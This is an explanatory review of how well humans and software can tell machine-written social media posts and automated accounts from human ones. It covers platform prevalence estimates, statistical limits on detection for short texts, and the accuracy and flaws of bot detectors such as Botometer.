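# Which online settings make machine-generated participation indistinguishable from human

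## What would it mean for a machine to pass as a human participant?

Machine-generated participation consists of posts, replies, reviews and survey answers that software writes and that appear online as a person's own. By the early 2010s, computer scientists were describing large populations of automated accounts on Twitter, as Gorwa and Guilbeault recount in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018). Most of these accounts posted fixed messages or copied other users, and they could not hold a conversation. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large collections of text to write new text on request, removed that limit.

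Machine text now fills a sizeable part of some feeds. Cui (2026), in *Scrolling through ghosts*, reported on posts scanned by users of a browser extension from GPTZero, an AI-detection company. Between July and October 2026, the software flagged 18% of these posts as AI. The share was 42% on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X and about 5% on Reddit and YouTube. The exact figures deserve some caution, because both the company and the people who install its extension have an interest in finding AI. The differences between platforms are harder to dismiss. Spero (2026), in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, used a rival company's data and also found LinkedIn highest and Reddit, at 4.4%, among the lowest.

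A setting is a place for taking part online, together with its usual text lengths, norms, membership rules and the information it displays about users. One site can contain several settings, such as opening posts and replies on Reddit, where Spero's software classified 98.1% of replies as human but 11.6% of opening posts as AI-written. Each setting also has a register, meaning its usual level of formality, amount of slang and rudeness, and common phrases, so a paragraph that looks ordinary on LinkedIn can look very odd under a football video.

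### Judges, evidence and standards

Whether a machine is indistinguishable from a person depends on who is judging, from what evidence and by what standard. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, specified all three in a test that still shapes the discussion. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a parlour game in which an interrogator, sitting apart from a man and a woman, questions both and must decide which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. They answer in typescript so that their voices don't identify them. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as when both players were human. Turing predicted that by about the end of the century an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes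 of questions.

In modern versions of the test, a judge asks questions in a chat window, but most people who encounter a machine online never ask it anything. Someone scrolling past a single post sees only the words and whatever the platform displays beside them, perhaps a name, a picture and a follower count. A conversation partner has much more to go on because they can ask a follow-up question, change the subject, return to an earlier remark and notice how fast the answers come.

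Software can do the judging too. A text detector scores only the words, comparing them with patterns from samples of human and machine writing, and it needs a fair number of words to do so. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) kept only posts of at least 50 words when they scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, and Spero's data have a similar minimum. These minimums exclude many ordinary replies.

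An account-level detector uses all of an account's public record. Botometer, for years the standard tool for research on Twitter, computed more than 1,000 features of an account. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) sorts them into six groups: profile data such as the number of followers, the account's friends, the content of its tweets, their sentiment, the network around it and the timing of its posts. The company that runs a platform has better evidence. Gorwa and Guilbeault list IP addresses, sign-in emails and browser fingerprints, none of which outside researchers can obtain.

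In experiments, a machine usually passes if judges do no better than guessing, which means they are right half the time when human and machine items are equally common. Other judges might still detect it. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) objects that success in tests with human readers may reflect the limits of human perception, since people routinely overlook small linguistic and emotional cues that software can measure.

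### Words and accounts

A machine that writes convincing replies can still fail to pass as a human participant, because its account also has a history, a posting rhythm and a circle of contacts. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, draws on a decade of bot research to argue that timing, regularity and network structure can reveal automation even where each message looks plausible. The text itself can also reveal automation once there is enough of it. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) compared synthetic and real posts on X in English and German, and found that single synthetic posts could look plausible but in bulk leaned towards positive emotion and needlessly complex sentences.

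On Moltbook, a social site for LLM agents, posts are supposed to come from machines, so the question is whether a human was directing them. *Manufactured Authenticity* describes a study that measured the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the gaps between an account's posts. Regular gaps suggest a schedule, while irregular ones suggest a person typing instructions. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) sorted 226,938 posts by topic and found one cluster of 118 identical messages, all from the most irregular posters. The rate of reciprocated ties was also 23 times lower than the 20–30% typical of human networks, another pattern that can't be seen in a single post.

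### Who counts as the author

A machine-sounding post may come from a fully automated account, a person who pasted in a model's text, or a person who had a model polish their own draft. A text detector cannot tell the first two apart, since the words may be identical. An account-level detector may classify the person who pasted the text as human, and correctly, because a human runs the account. Studies of "AI posts" and studies of "bots" can therefore report very different numbers for the same platform and both be right. LinkedIn's 42% is not an estimate of its bots, since LinkedIn offers users a button for AI help with their posts, and Spero reads the figures as showing that people readily let AI speak for them under their real names.

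The terms for different kinds of accounts were inconsistent long before LLMs. Gorwa and Guilbeault propose "social bot" for an automated social media account and "sockpuppet" for a false identity that a person operates by hand. A "cyborg" falls between the two. An earlier definition calls it a "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot", but nobody has settled how much automation separates these categories. For example, it is unclear whether a newspaper's account is a bot if it tweets headlines automatically and an editor checks it occasionally. Journalists writing about "Russian bots" in the 2016 American election often meant paid human operators.

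Some automated accounts do not impersonate anyone. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,389 accounts that Reddit users had identified as bots, and many of them did useful jobs such as moderation. Covert accounts often vanish before enough users have voted on them, so the sample undercounts bots that try to pass as human. Inferring automation from content can instead misclassify people as bots. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) called an account "agentic" if its ten most recent posts consisted only of synthetic imagery, a rule that would also include a person who posts AI-generated images by hand.

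Human drafts polished by AI are the hardest to classify. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had five models from 2023 and 2024 edit 300 human texts, written before LLMs were widespread, to varying degrees. After "extremely minor" edits by the oldest model, Llama 2, the commercial detectors ZeroGPT, Pangram and GPTZero flagged 32%, 43% and 65% of the texts. More editing often made little difference: one open detector flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and Jari (2025) found that lightly polishing human articles reduced a commercial detector's accuracy from 92% to 12%.

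Those results are alarming if a polished text is still human. If it counts as AI, the same flags become successes and the 12% becomes something like 88%. The data cannot settle which reading is right, and researchers have gone different ways:

- Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, count any text "generated with or revised by" a language model as AI-generated.
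- The demonstration version of *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for scientific papers, merges polished text with human text.
- Wu and colleagues avoid the yes-or-no choice and give each post a score from 0 to 1 for the extent of AI involvement.

Whether mixed texts are counted can change which platform appears to have the most AI-generated writing. In Spero's data, LinkedIn had the highest share of fully AI-generated long posts, at more than 40%. When mixed texts were also counted, long articles on X overtook it, with 23.9% fully generated and another 22.9% mixed or AI-assisted.

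Platforms disagree in the same way. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) contrasts the video app TikTok, whose definition covers anything AI generated or modified, with the art site Pixiv, which limits the term to works made entirely or mostly by AI. The technology forum Hacker News forbids both generated and AI-edited comments, including those where a model only corrected the grammar, a rule that took effect on 11 March 2026 according to AIToolly (2026). Reddit began labelling permitted automated accounts that same month but has no general rule against using AI to write posts, as Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* noted.

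### How to measure a judge

Accuracy is the share of judgments that are right. The false positive rate is the share of human items that a judge wrongly calls machine-made, and the base rate is the share of all accounts or texts in a setting that are machine-made. Most detectors produce a score, so somebody has to pick the threshold above which an item is flagged. The area under the curve (AUC) measures performance across all possible thresholds. The curve plots the share of machine items caught against the false positive rate at each threshold. The AUC equals the chance that the detector scores a random machine item higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

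Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine accounts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 200 of 10,000 accounts (2%) are machines, it catches 180 of them and wrongly flags 490 people, so only about 27% of its flags are right. If 20% of the accounts are machines, it catches 1,800 and wrongly flags 400 people, so about 82% of its flags are right.

| Base rate | Machines flagged | Humans flagged | Flags that are right | Accuracy |
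|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 92.5% |

In general, with catch rate *c*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of flags that are right is *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), which is a form of Bayes' rule. Accuracy is misleading here because it is highest at the 2% base rate, where the smallest share of flags is right. A judge who called every account human would score 98% there. At that base rate, a moderator who banned every flagged account would remove nearly three people for every machine. The detector is close to useless for deciding bans in that setting, though it would still help someone choose which accounts to examine by hand. At a base rate of 20%, it is a decent tool. The bottom row shows the usual laboratory test, with equal numbers of humans and machines, which makes the detector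 look best.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, ran Botometer for three months in 2019 on accounts already known to be human or bot, including politicians and openly declared bots. They then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, a common estimate for Twitter at the time. The AUC stayed at 0.85, because AUC does not depend on the base rate. But at a threshold used in an earlier study of German party followers, only 59% of the flagged accounts were bots, and the tool missed about 80% of all the bots. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged only about 2.5% of the human accounts.

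Nobody knows the base rate in advance, and it is often what the researcher wants to find out. *Social Bots* (2023) explains that the third version of Botometer turned its scores into probabilities by assuming a base rate of 15%. Gallwitz (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, objected that moving the threshold amounts to changing the assumed base rate, so researchers who expect many bots will set it low and find many. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* gives widely differing estimates for Twitter, with 5% in the company's own report for 2021, as much as 20% according to Elon Musk, and 9% to 15% in an academic estimate for 2017. A flag from the detector in the example would be right a little under half the time if the company's figure were correct, and 82% of the time if Musk's were.

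Researchers can correct for a detector's errors by measuring them in the setting where it will run. In the example, the detector flags 6.7% of accounts when the true share is 2%. Given both error rates, the true share can be calculated as (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 0.02. Visokay and colleagues applied a much more elaborate version of this correction to the web. Pages from before 2022 contain almost no LLM text, so nearly all flags on them are mistakes, and the researchers used them to estimate false positives separately by language, length and type of site. After correction, they estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Social platforms rarely give outsiders access to a comparable archive.

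The main question is how much a machine's success in passing as human depends on the model and how much on the setting, which includes the amount of text, the register people expect, how long accounts last and what a judge can check besides the text. If the model matters most, each new release should make machines harder to spot everywhere, but if the setting matters most, the same model should pass in some places and fail in others.

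## How does the amount of text limit what any judge can know?

Depending on the setting, a judge may see only two words under a video or years of posts by the same person. The amount of text limits every judge, including any built in the future, because a few words may not hold enough evidence to tell a person from a machine. Researchers have derived this limit mathematically and shown how it loosens as text accumulates.

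### The total variation bound

Suppose people replying to a friend's job announcement write "Congratulations!" 60% of the time, "Well deserved!" 30% of the time and a private joke the other 10%. A model writes "Congratulations!" 70% of the time, "Well deserved!" 30% of the time and never a joke. A judge who flags every "Congratulations!" catches 70% of machine replies and wrongly flags 60% of human ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. The largest gap any rule can produce is called the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, and here it is this same 0.1. TV is 0 when people and the model write every possible text equally often, and 1 when they have no text in common.

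Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used TV to cap the AUC of any detector:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

A detector with a fixed threshold flags some set of texts. Its catch rate is the probability that the machine writes a text in that set, and its false positive rate is the probability that a human does. The catch rate can therefore exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots catch rate against false positive rate. A detector that does no better than chance follows the diagonal, which gives an area of 1/2. The best conceivable curve runs parallel to the diagonal at a height of TV above it, which adds TV to the area. But the catch rate can't exceed 100%, which cuts off a triangle with two sides of length TV and an area of TV²/2. The AUC is therefore at most 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

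In the congratulations example, the cap is about 0.6. A TV of 0.2 caps the AUC at 0.68, and an AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. Accusing individuals requires a much higher TV. Sadasivan and colleagues calculate that a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89 to catch 90% of machine texts while wrongly flagging only 1% of human ones.

This argument doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it also covers a human reader who sees only the text. If the judge also sees the account's age or posting times, the bound applies to the text and this information together. Their combined TV can't be smaller than the TV of the text alone, and it may be far larger.

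*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) derives the same cap from an older statistical result, Le Cam's lemma. It also shows that calling a text machine-written if the model is more likely than a person to write it always achieves the largest gap. Nobody can apply this rule exactly, because nobody knows how likely every possible post is, so real detectors approximate it and may fall well short. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. So a classifier that is right 80% of the time proves that TV is at least 0.6, as Garland (2026) points out in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*. A classifier that does no better than guessing proves very little, since a better one may exist, yet any claim that a model's posts are undetectable in some setting rests on failures like this.

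Total variation distance (TV) compares the text of one model, given particular instructions, with the text of the people in one setting. Sadasivan and colleagues note that the human text may come from a single person or group, and the machine text from a model trained to mimic them. A model that blends in perfectly in the comments under job announcements could have a TV close to 1 on a beekeeping forum where regulars tell stories about their own hives.

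TV also depends on the model. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated the TV between ordinary web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model. They sorted all tokens (words or pieces of words) into five groups and compared sequences of group labels, because there are far too many possible texts to count. The estimated TV shrank as the model grew, at every sequence length they tried. They concluded that detection would get harder as models improved. That is a reasonable conclusion, but the experiment compared the models with web text in general, so it doesn't show how close any model comes to the writing of a particular community.

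People within a setting also write differently from one another. Garland's argument concerns students accused of cheating, but it applies to any mixed population. Suppose that 10% of people write so much like the model that the TV between their writing and its output is only 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of machine texts must then wrongly flag at least 75% of the texts by these people, and so at least 7.5% of all human texts. If moderators insist that nobody face a false positive rate above 1%, and the person who writes most like the model is at a distance of 0.05, their detector can catch at most 6% of machine texts. This problem would remain even if models stopped improving. Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

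### How evidence adds up over many posts

Chakraborty and colleagues replied that the cap on a single text is too pessimistic in practice. Someone judging a Twitter account usually has many posts to look at. If the TV for one post is δ, and δ is above zero, the TV between whole collections of posts rises towards 1 as the collections grow. For an AUC of *ε*, the number of posts required is of the order of

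*n* ≈ (1/δ²) × ln(1/(1 − *ε*))

The proof uses the definition of TV, which implies that the machine writes some kind of post more often than people do, by a margin of δ. If a judge counts the posts of that kind among an account's *n* posts, the expected counts for human and machine accounts differ by δ*n*, while random variation grows only with the square root of *n*, so the judge can tell the accounts apart given enough posts. Halving δ quadruples the number of posts required. With δ = 0.08 and a target AUC of 0.9, the formula gives about 360 posts.

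Chakraborty and colleagues present the result as the minimum number of posts needed, but their proof shows that roughly this many are enough. The proof also assumes that the best detector always reaches the upper bound on the AUC. Correcting this changes the formula's constant but not the 1/δ² term. Some machines can be detected from far fewer posts than the formula suggests. For example, if 8% of a machine's posts contain a phrase that no person uses, the phrase will usually appear within a few dozen posts.

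Suppose a detector scores every post, and the scores of human and machine posts follow normal distributions with the same spread. The average machine post scores 0.2 standard deviations higher, so the two distributions overlap almost completely. Averaging *n* independent posts from one account keeps the difference between the means but divides the spread by √*n*, so the gap grows to 0.2√*n* standard deviations.

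| Posts averaged | Gap in standard deviations | TV | AUC | Machines caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 2% |
| 25 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 400 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 95% |

TV is 2Φ(gap/2) − 1 and the AUC is Φ(gap/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With a hundred posts, a nearly useless detector reaches an AUC of 0.92, but a platform that allowed only 1% false positives would still miss nearly two thirds of the machine accounts.

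All of this assumes that the posts are independent draws from the same distribution, all human or all machine. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024) calls that assumption "unnatural", and the objection is fair for posts from one account. Some people write stiffly in everything they post. Averaging a thousand of their posts measures their stiffness precisely but doesn't help much in deciding whether a machine wrote them. If a tenth of the variation in scores comes from stable differences between accounts, a hundred posts are worth only about nine independent ones, and the AUC in the example is 0.67 instead of 0.92. Adding more posts barely helps, because the average is already nearly as informative as it can get.

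Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for dependent posts, which divides the posts into clusters, such as topics, and assumes the clusters are independent of each other. The required number of posts rises with the size of the clusters and the strength of the dependence within them. This works if an account has many separate clusters. If all its posts form a single cluster, the required number rises with each post the judge collects, and once the dependence is stronger than about half of δ, no number of posts satisfies the formula.

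*Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Chen and Wang, 2024) addresses the related problem of judging an account continuously as it posts. If a detector correctly classifies 99% of human posts, a judge who flags an account as soon as any one post looks machine-made would wrongly flag 63% of people within 100 posts. For each new text, Chen and Wang's method instead places an imaginary bet that the detector's score differs from that of a randomly chosen human text by more than an allowance for ordinary differences between writers. If a human wrote the texts, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that they ever multiply the starting stake by 20 is at most 5%. The judge can therefore check after every post and flag the account once the stake has grown 20-fold.

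The researchers tested the method on news stories about the 2024 Olympics, written by Google models of the time. The best versions needed about 100 texts when the researchers supplied the right allowance for differences among human writers, and did only slightly worse when the method had to estimate it from the first few texts. Many of the other versions needed around 300 texts when they had to estimate it. That is a lot of text, since a news story is longer than most posts. Because of the allowance, the method can never identify the machine if human writers differ from one another as much as the machine differs from them.

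*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on Twitter bots that had revealed themselves through their own messages. The best classifier for whole accounts had an AUC of 0.72 on single messages. Averaging its scores raised the AUC to about 0.97 with 20 messages per account and to 0.989 with all of an account's messages. Under the normal model in the table, 20 independent messages would have given 0.995. The 0.97 corresponds to about 10 independent messages and the 0.989 to about 15, so messages from the same account seem to repeat much of the same evidence. Today's bots are probably harder to detect, since these accounts were old and had already revealed themselves.

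In *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), a classifier that used the content of posts had an AUC of 0.78 for the least active quarter of accounts, 0.91 for the second most active quarter, and 0.84 for the most active. Each group had about 180 accounts, so some of the drop from 0.91 to 0.84 may be chance, but it is consistent with extra posts no longer helping at some point.

If an operator spreads 100 posts over 100 accounts, the judge sees only one post per account, and the AUC in the worked example stays at 0.56. As a group, the posts still contain a lot of evidence, but only for someone who knows that they belong together. Mixed with 900 human posts in a discussion, they raise the discussion's average score by 0.02 standard deviations, while chance alone typically moves it by about 0.03. Chakraborty and colleagues' reply therefore works for accounts that last, but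 where a new account costs almost nothing, the pessimistic result for a single text applies.

### Why formulaic text carries little evidence

Two posts of the same length can carry different amounts of evidence about who wrote them. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a text that begins "The quick brown fox". Nearly every person and model will continue it the same way, so the continuation gives almost no clue to who wrote it. Such text has low entropy, meaning that each word is easy to predict from the words before it.

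Formulaic registers are full of low-entropy text. If 70% of replies in a setting are stock phrases that people and a model use equally often, and the TV among the remaining replies is 0.4, the TV for the whole setting is only 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The cap on the AUC for one reply falls from 0.82 to 0.61, and by the 1/δ² rule a judge needs about eleven times as many replies. Stock phrases provide evidence if the model uses them at a different rate than people do, as in the congratulations example, but a judge needs many replies to detect the difference.

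Garland expects the same effect in student work. An assignment to summarise an article in 500 words makes students' texts more alike and also constrains the model, so student and model texts overlap more. An assignment to relate a theory to one's own life should reduce the overlap. This expectation is theoretical, and Garland did not measure it, but it fits the congratulations thread and the storytelling forum well.

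A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's choice of words. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) notes that a text must have some entropy, or unpredictability, before it can carry a watermark that is both undetectable to outsiders and hard to remove. Where there is only one natural way to write something, changing a word to leave a mark would look odd.

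Han, Xu and Cai (2026), in *When Less is More*, tested how much predictable words contribute to detection. Their detector compares how surprising each token is with how surprising a token in that position should be, then averages the result over the text. For five small, older models, dropping the most predictable half of the tokens raised the average AUC from 0.85 to 0.93, because these models' badly calibrated probabilities for predictable words had distorted the score. For GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, the same step lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.79 and from 0.88 to 0.84. The predictable words in their output were not notably misleading, and removing them left fewer tokens to average, which made the score noisier. So for the stronger models, a judge can't make up for a short text by focusing on its least predictable words.

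### Detector performance at different lengths

*How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) has the most detailed recent measurements. Janga and Zhan took Wikipedia articles, news stories and Amazon reviews from before the LLM era, and had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, write passages on the same topics. They cut the texts to fixed lengths in tokens and, for each length, set each detector's threshold so that it flagged about 5% of human texts. One detector, Binoculars, compares how predictable a text is to two related language models. Another, the log-likelihood detector, averages how probable each token is according to GPT-2.

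| Length in tokens | Machine texts caught by Binoculars | Machine texts caught by log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 5.1% |
| 30 | 15.7% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 36.3% |

Flagging texts at random would catch 5%, so the log-likelihood detector is useless at 10 and 20 tokens. At 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, Binoculars still misses four machine texts in ten. Janga and Zhan also give a formula for the minimum length a detector needs:

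*n* ≥ (1/*ρ*) × ((*z*₁*σ*₀ + *z*₂*σ*₁) / (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀))²

Here *μ*₀ and *μ*₁ are the average scores per token for human and machine text, and *σ*₀ and *σ*₁ are their standard deviations. *z*₁ and *z*₂ depend on the error rates the user will accept (1.64 for 5% false positives and 0.84 for a catch rate of 80%), and *ρ*, which is at most 1, adjusts for the dependence between neighbouring words. As with posts, the amount of text needed follows an inverse-square law, so a detector with half the difference per token needs four times the text. For log-likelihood, the formula gives about 1,100 tokens for an 80% catch rate, but this is an extrapolation, since the experiments used no text longer than 200 tokens.

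A detection threshold set on longer texts also gives the wrong error rate on shorter ones. When Janga and Zhan set the threshold for Binoculars on 200-token texts and applied it to 10-token texts, it wrongly flagged 29% of human texts instead of the intended 5%. An average over 10 tokens is much noisier than one over 200, so many more human texts cross the threshold by chance. The log-likelihood detector flagged only 1% of human texts, because its scores for human text also shift at short lengths, and it caught fewer machine-written texts as a result.

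*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) found both problems in texts of 50 words. Fast-DetectGPT, which compares the words of a text with the alternatives a language model would expect, caught 72% of longer machine texts but only 32% of short ones, with a false positive rate of 1% in both cases. Another detector, RADAR, caught 24% of the longer machine texts and 74% of the short ones, but at the same threshold it also flagged 61% of the short human texts. Binoculars held steady in these tests but declined steeply in the table, which may be because the texts and thresholds were different.

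Other studies also found that detectors do worse on shorter texts. In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025), every detector got worse as the researchers cut student essays from about 300 words to 50. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), the new detector improved with each increase in length from 64 to 128 to 256 tokens. The texts were the same at each length, so differences in subject matter could not explain the improvement. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the human texts that a detector wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, while those it judged correctly averaged 421.

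Detectors trained on examples from the setting where they are used need far less text than detectors without such training. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) trained a separate classifier for each text length on academic writing. The AUC was about 0.85 at 25 characters, which is four or five words, and between 0.93 and 0.98 at 125 characters. Trokhymovych and colleagues trained classifiers on Reddit and Telegram messages paired with AI imitations of the same users. For messages of up to 50 characters, their classifier based on the language model RoBERTa had an AUC of 0.92, while Fast-DetectGPT, which had no such training, had 0.62. For messages over 150 characters, the figures were 0.99 and 0.78.

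By Sadasivan and colleagues' bound, an AUC of 0.92 is possible only if TV is at least 0.6. So even these very short messages differed a great deal from the human ones, and much of the weakness of general-purpose detectors on short text comes from not being tuned to the relevant differences. Some of the difference may be mundane, since the human messages contained links far more often than the imitations.

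The amount of text a judge needs therefore depends on what the judge already knows. A general-purpose detector is weak below about 200 tokens and probably needs several hundred to classify a single text reliably. A classifier trained on the right model and setting can work with a sentence or two, but it may lose this advantage if either changes. The RoBERTa classifier's AUC for single messages was 0.97 on the imitations it was trained to recognise and 0.71 on the self-revealing Twitter bots.

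## How accurate is account-level bot detection, before and after language models?

A whole account provides far more evidence than one short post, and published tests of account-level detectors often report accuracy above 90%. Much of that accuracy came from the way researchers collected their test accounts. Language models have since made detection harder, but how much harder depends on how good the detectors were before.

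### From labelled accounts to a bot score

Most account-level detectors are classifiers trained on accounts that researchers have labeled as human or bot. The researchers describe each account with numbers called features, such as its age, its follower count, the share of its posts that are retweets, and the time between posts. The classifier learns which combinations of features separate the two groups and uses them to classify new accounts.

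Researchers at Indiana University released Botometer, the best-known of these tools, in 2014 under the name BotOrNot. It uses a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree applies yes-or-no tests to an account, such as whether it has more than 100 followers, and classifies it as human or bot. In the early versions, an account's score was the share of trees that classified it as a bot. Many users took a score of 0.7 to mean a 70% chance that the account was automated, so the makers switched to a scale from 0 to 5, as they explain in *Social Bots*. They report an AUC between 0.90 and 0.94 for the early versions.

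Network-based detectors also use information about an account's contacts. A graph neural network represents each account as a set of numbers, then repeatedly blends them with those of connected accounts, so an account with an ordinary profile can look suspicious because of its connections. These detectors need data on who follows whom. The TwiBot datasets, which many researchers use as benchmarks, supply this data for Twitter. TwiBot-20 covers 229,573 users, about 8,300 of them labeled, and TwiBot-22 has labels for close to a million. Outside the benchmarks, collecting follow lists has been slow because Twitter limited how fast researchers could download them.

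Detectors can also compare accounts with one another, without labelled examples. One such method, digital DNA, writes an account's history as a string of letters, with one letter for each kind of action, such as a tweet, a reply or a retweet. It then looks for long stretches of letters that a group of accounts share. Two people will rarely take the same fifty actions in the same order, but accounts that run on the same program often will.

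### Bots that passed before language models

In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (2017), Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues studied spam bots that already looked like people. Almost 1,000 of them promoted a candidate in the 2014 election for mayor of Rome. These bots used stolen photos and invented biographies, had thousands of followers, and posted a few tweets a day, mainly quotations, songs and videos. Whenever the candidate tweeted, they all retweeted him within minutes. A second group advertised a mobile app, and a third advertised products on Amazon.

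The researchers paid 247 Twitter users to judge more than 4,000 accounts, with three people judging each account and the majority deciding. They recognised 91% of older, cruder spam bots and 92% of genuine accounts, but only 24% of the newer bots. The first two figures slightly overstate people's accuracy, because they had to pass a test made up partly of such accounts before their answers counted. Twitter did no better with the newer bots. Years after the accounts were created, it had suspended 99% of one group that spread scam links but less than 5% of each of the newer groups, although it may have considered some of those harmless.

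BotOrNot caught 95% of the Amazon bots and 21% of the Rome bots. The Rome bots didn't need a language model to evade it because they copied text that people had written. Digital DNA caught 97% of the Rome bots and 86% of the Amazon bots, and wrongly flagged at most 2% of genuine accounts. But this comparison favours digital DNA, because Cresci and colleagues had labelled the bots by looking for similar behaviour across accounts, which is also what digital DNA measures.

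Botometer also mistook people for bots. Gallwitz and Michael Kreil ran it on accounts known to belong to real people. In April 2018, it classified 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots at the usual threshold. By May 2019 this had dropped to 0.4%, perhaps because its developers had added members of Congress to the training data as examples of humans. That month it still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa, and it missed 61% of the openly automated accounts in a collection called Botwiki.

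Gallwitz and Kreil then repeated a study that had found 9.9% bots among the followers of German political parties during the 2017 election campaign. With the same threshold in May 2019, Botometer flagged 51.8% of the followers. They inspected the posting times, apps and conversations of 109 flagged accounts, evenly spaced through the list. They found no social bots among these accounts or among the hundreds of flagged accounts they checked from other studies. They counted an automated account as a social bot only if it posed as a person and tried to manipulate opinion, but they report that very few of the accounts showed any automation.

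The 51.8% looks even stranger next to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test. At the same threshold, Botometer flagged only about a fifth of their bots and a smaller share of their humans. With those error rates, it could not flag more than about 20% of any population, even one made up entirely of bots. It must therefore have scored ordinary German Twitter users very differently from the politicians and declared bots in their samples. Error rates measured on one set of accounts can be badly wrong for another, so correcting a bot count with rates from a different set would only add a second mistake.

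The reliability of the inspections depends on whether a careful person can recognise a bot by looking at one account at a time. Cresci and colleagues' experiment suggests that people often can't, so some of the flagged accounts may have been bots that Gallwitz and Kreil mistook for people. But they looked beyond the profiles to apps and posting times, and many of the accounts belonged to people with verifiable careers. It is hard to believe that more than a small fraction of the 270,000 flagged followers were bots.

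### Why simple rules did so well

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) found one explanation for why detectors score well on benchmarks but often fail in use, which is how the benchmark data were collected. For *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, they trained very small decision trees on the most popular datasets. On Cresci and colleagues' data, checking whether an account had ever used the word "earthquake" classified 98% of the accounts correctly. The genuine accounts came from a project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who tweeted about earthquakes and asked them for details. The people who answered became the dataset's humans, as its creators later confirmed.

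On TwiBot-20, checking only whether an account had Twitter's verified badge classified 82% of accounts correctly, five percentage points below the best published detector. The dataset contains many verified accounts because its collection started from well-known users and spread through their contacts, and every verified account was automatically labelled human. In a 2011 dataset, account creation date separated most spam accounts from genuine ones, probably because Twitter removed spammers quickly, so most of those still active were new.

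Rules like these often fail on accounts from other datasets. Hays and colleagues trained a random forest on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out. When they left out TwiBot-20, its accuracy there was 52%, about the same as guessing, compared with about 80% on accounts from the datasets it had learned from. It did well mainly when the left-out dataset shared accounts or collection methods with the others. The forest used only four numbers per account (followers, accounts followed, tweets and membership of Twitter lists). A tool with 1,000 features might transfer better, though results were similar in a related test that trained on one dataset at a time and used every feature that the two datasets had in common.

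The 58 papers that Hays and colleagues found using these datasets are mostly about building detectors, but other researchers use the finished tools to remove bots before studying elections or false news. If a tool has learned to classify people without a badge as bots, it will remove ordinary people from the data and leave the famous ones.

### What Botometer's makers replied

*Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (2019), a paper by Botometer's developers, describes an arms race in which any detector goes out of date unless its training data and features are constantly updated. The developers kept adding datasets to Botometer. A later version combined separate classifiers for different types of bot, such as spammers, fake followers and political bots, so that each classifier had to recognise only one type.

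Hays and colleagues also found that, within a single type of bot, a simple rule could tell which dataset an account came from. One question correctly sorted 97% of the fake followers between two datasets. So "fake follower" in these data means something closer to "account from this particular vendor", and a classifier trained on the accounts of two vendors may not recognise those of a third. Adding datasets helps only if they resemble the bots the tool will be used to detect.

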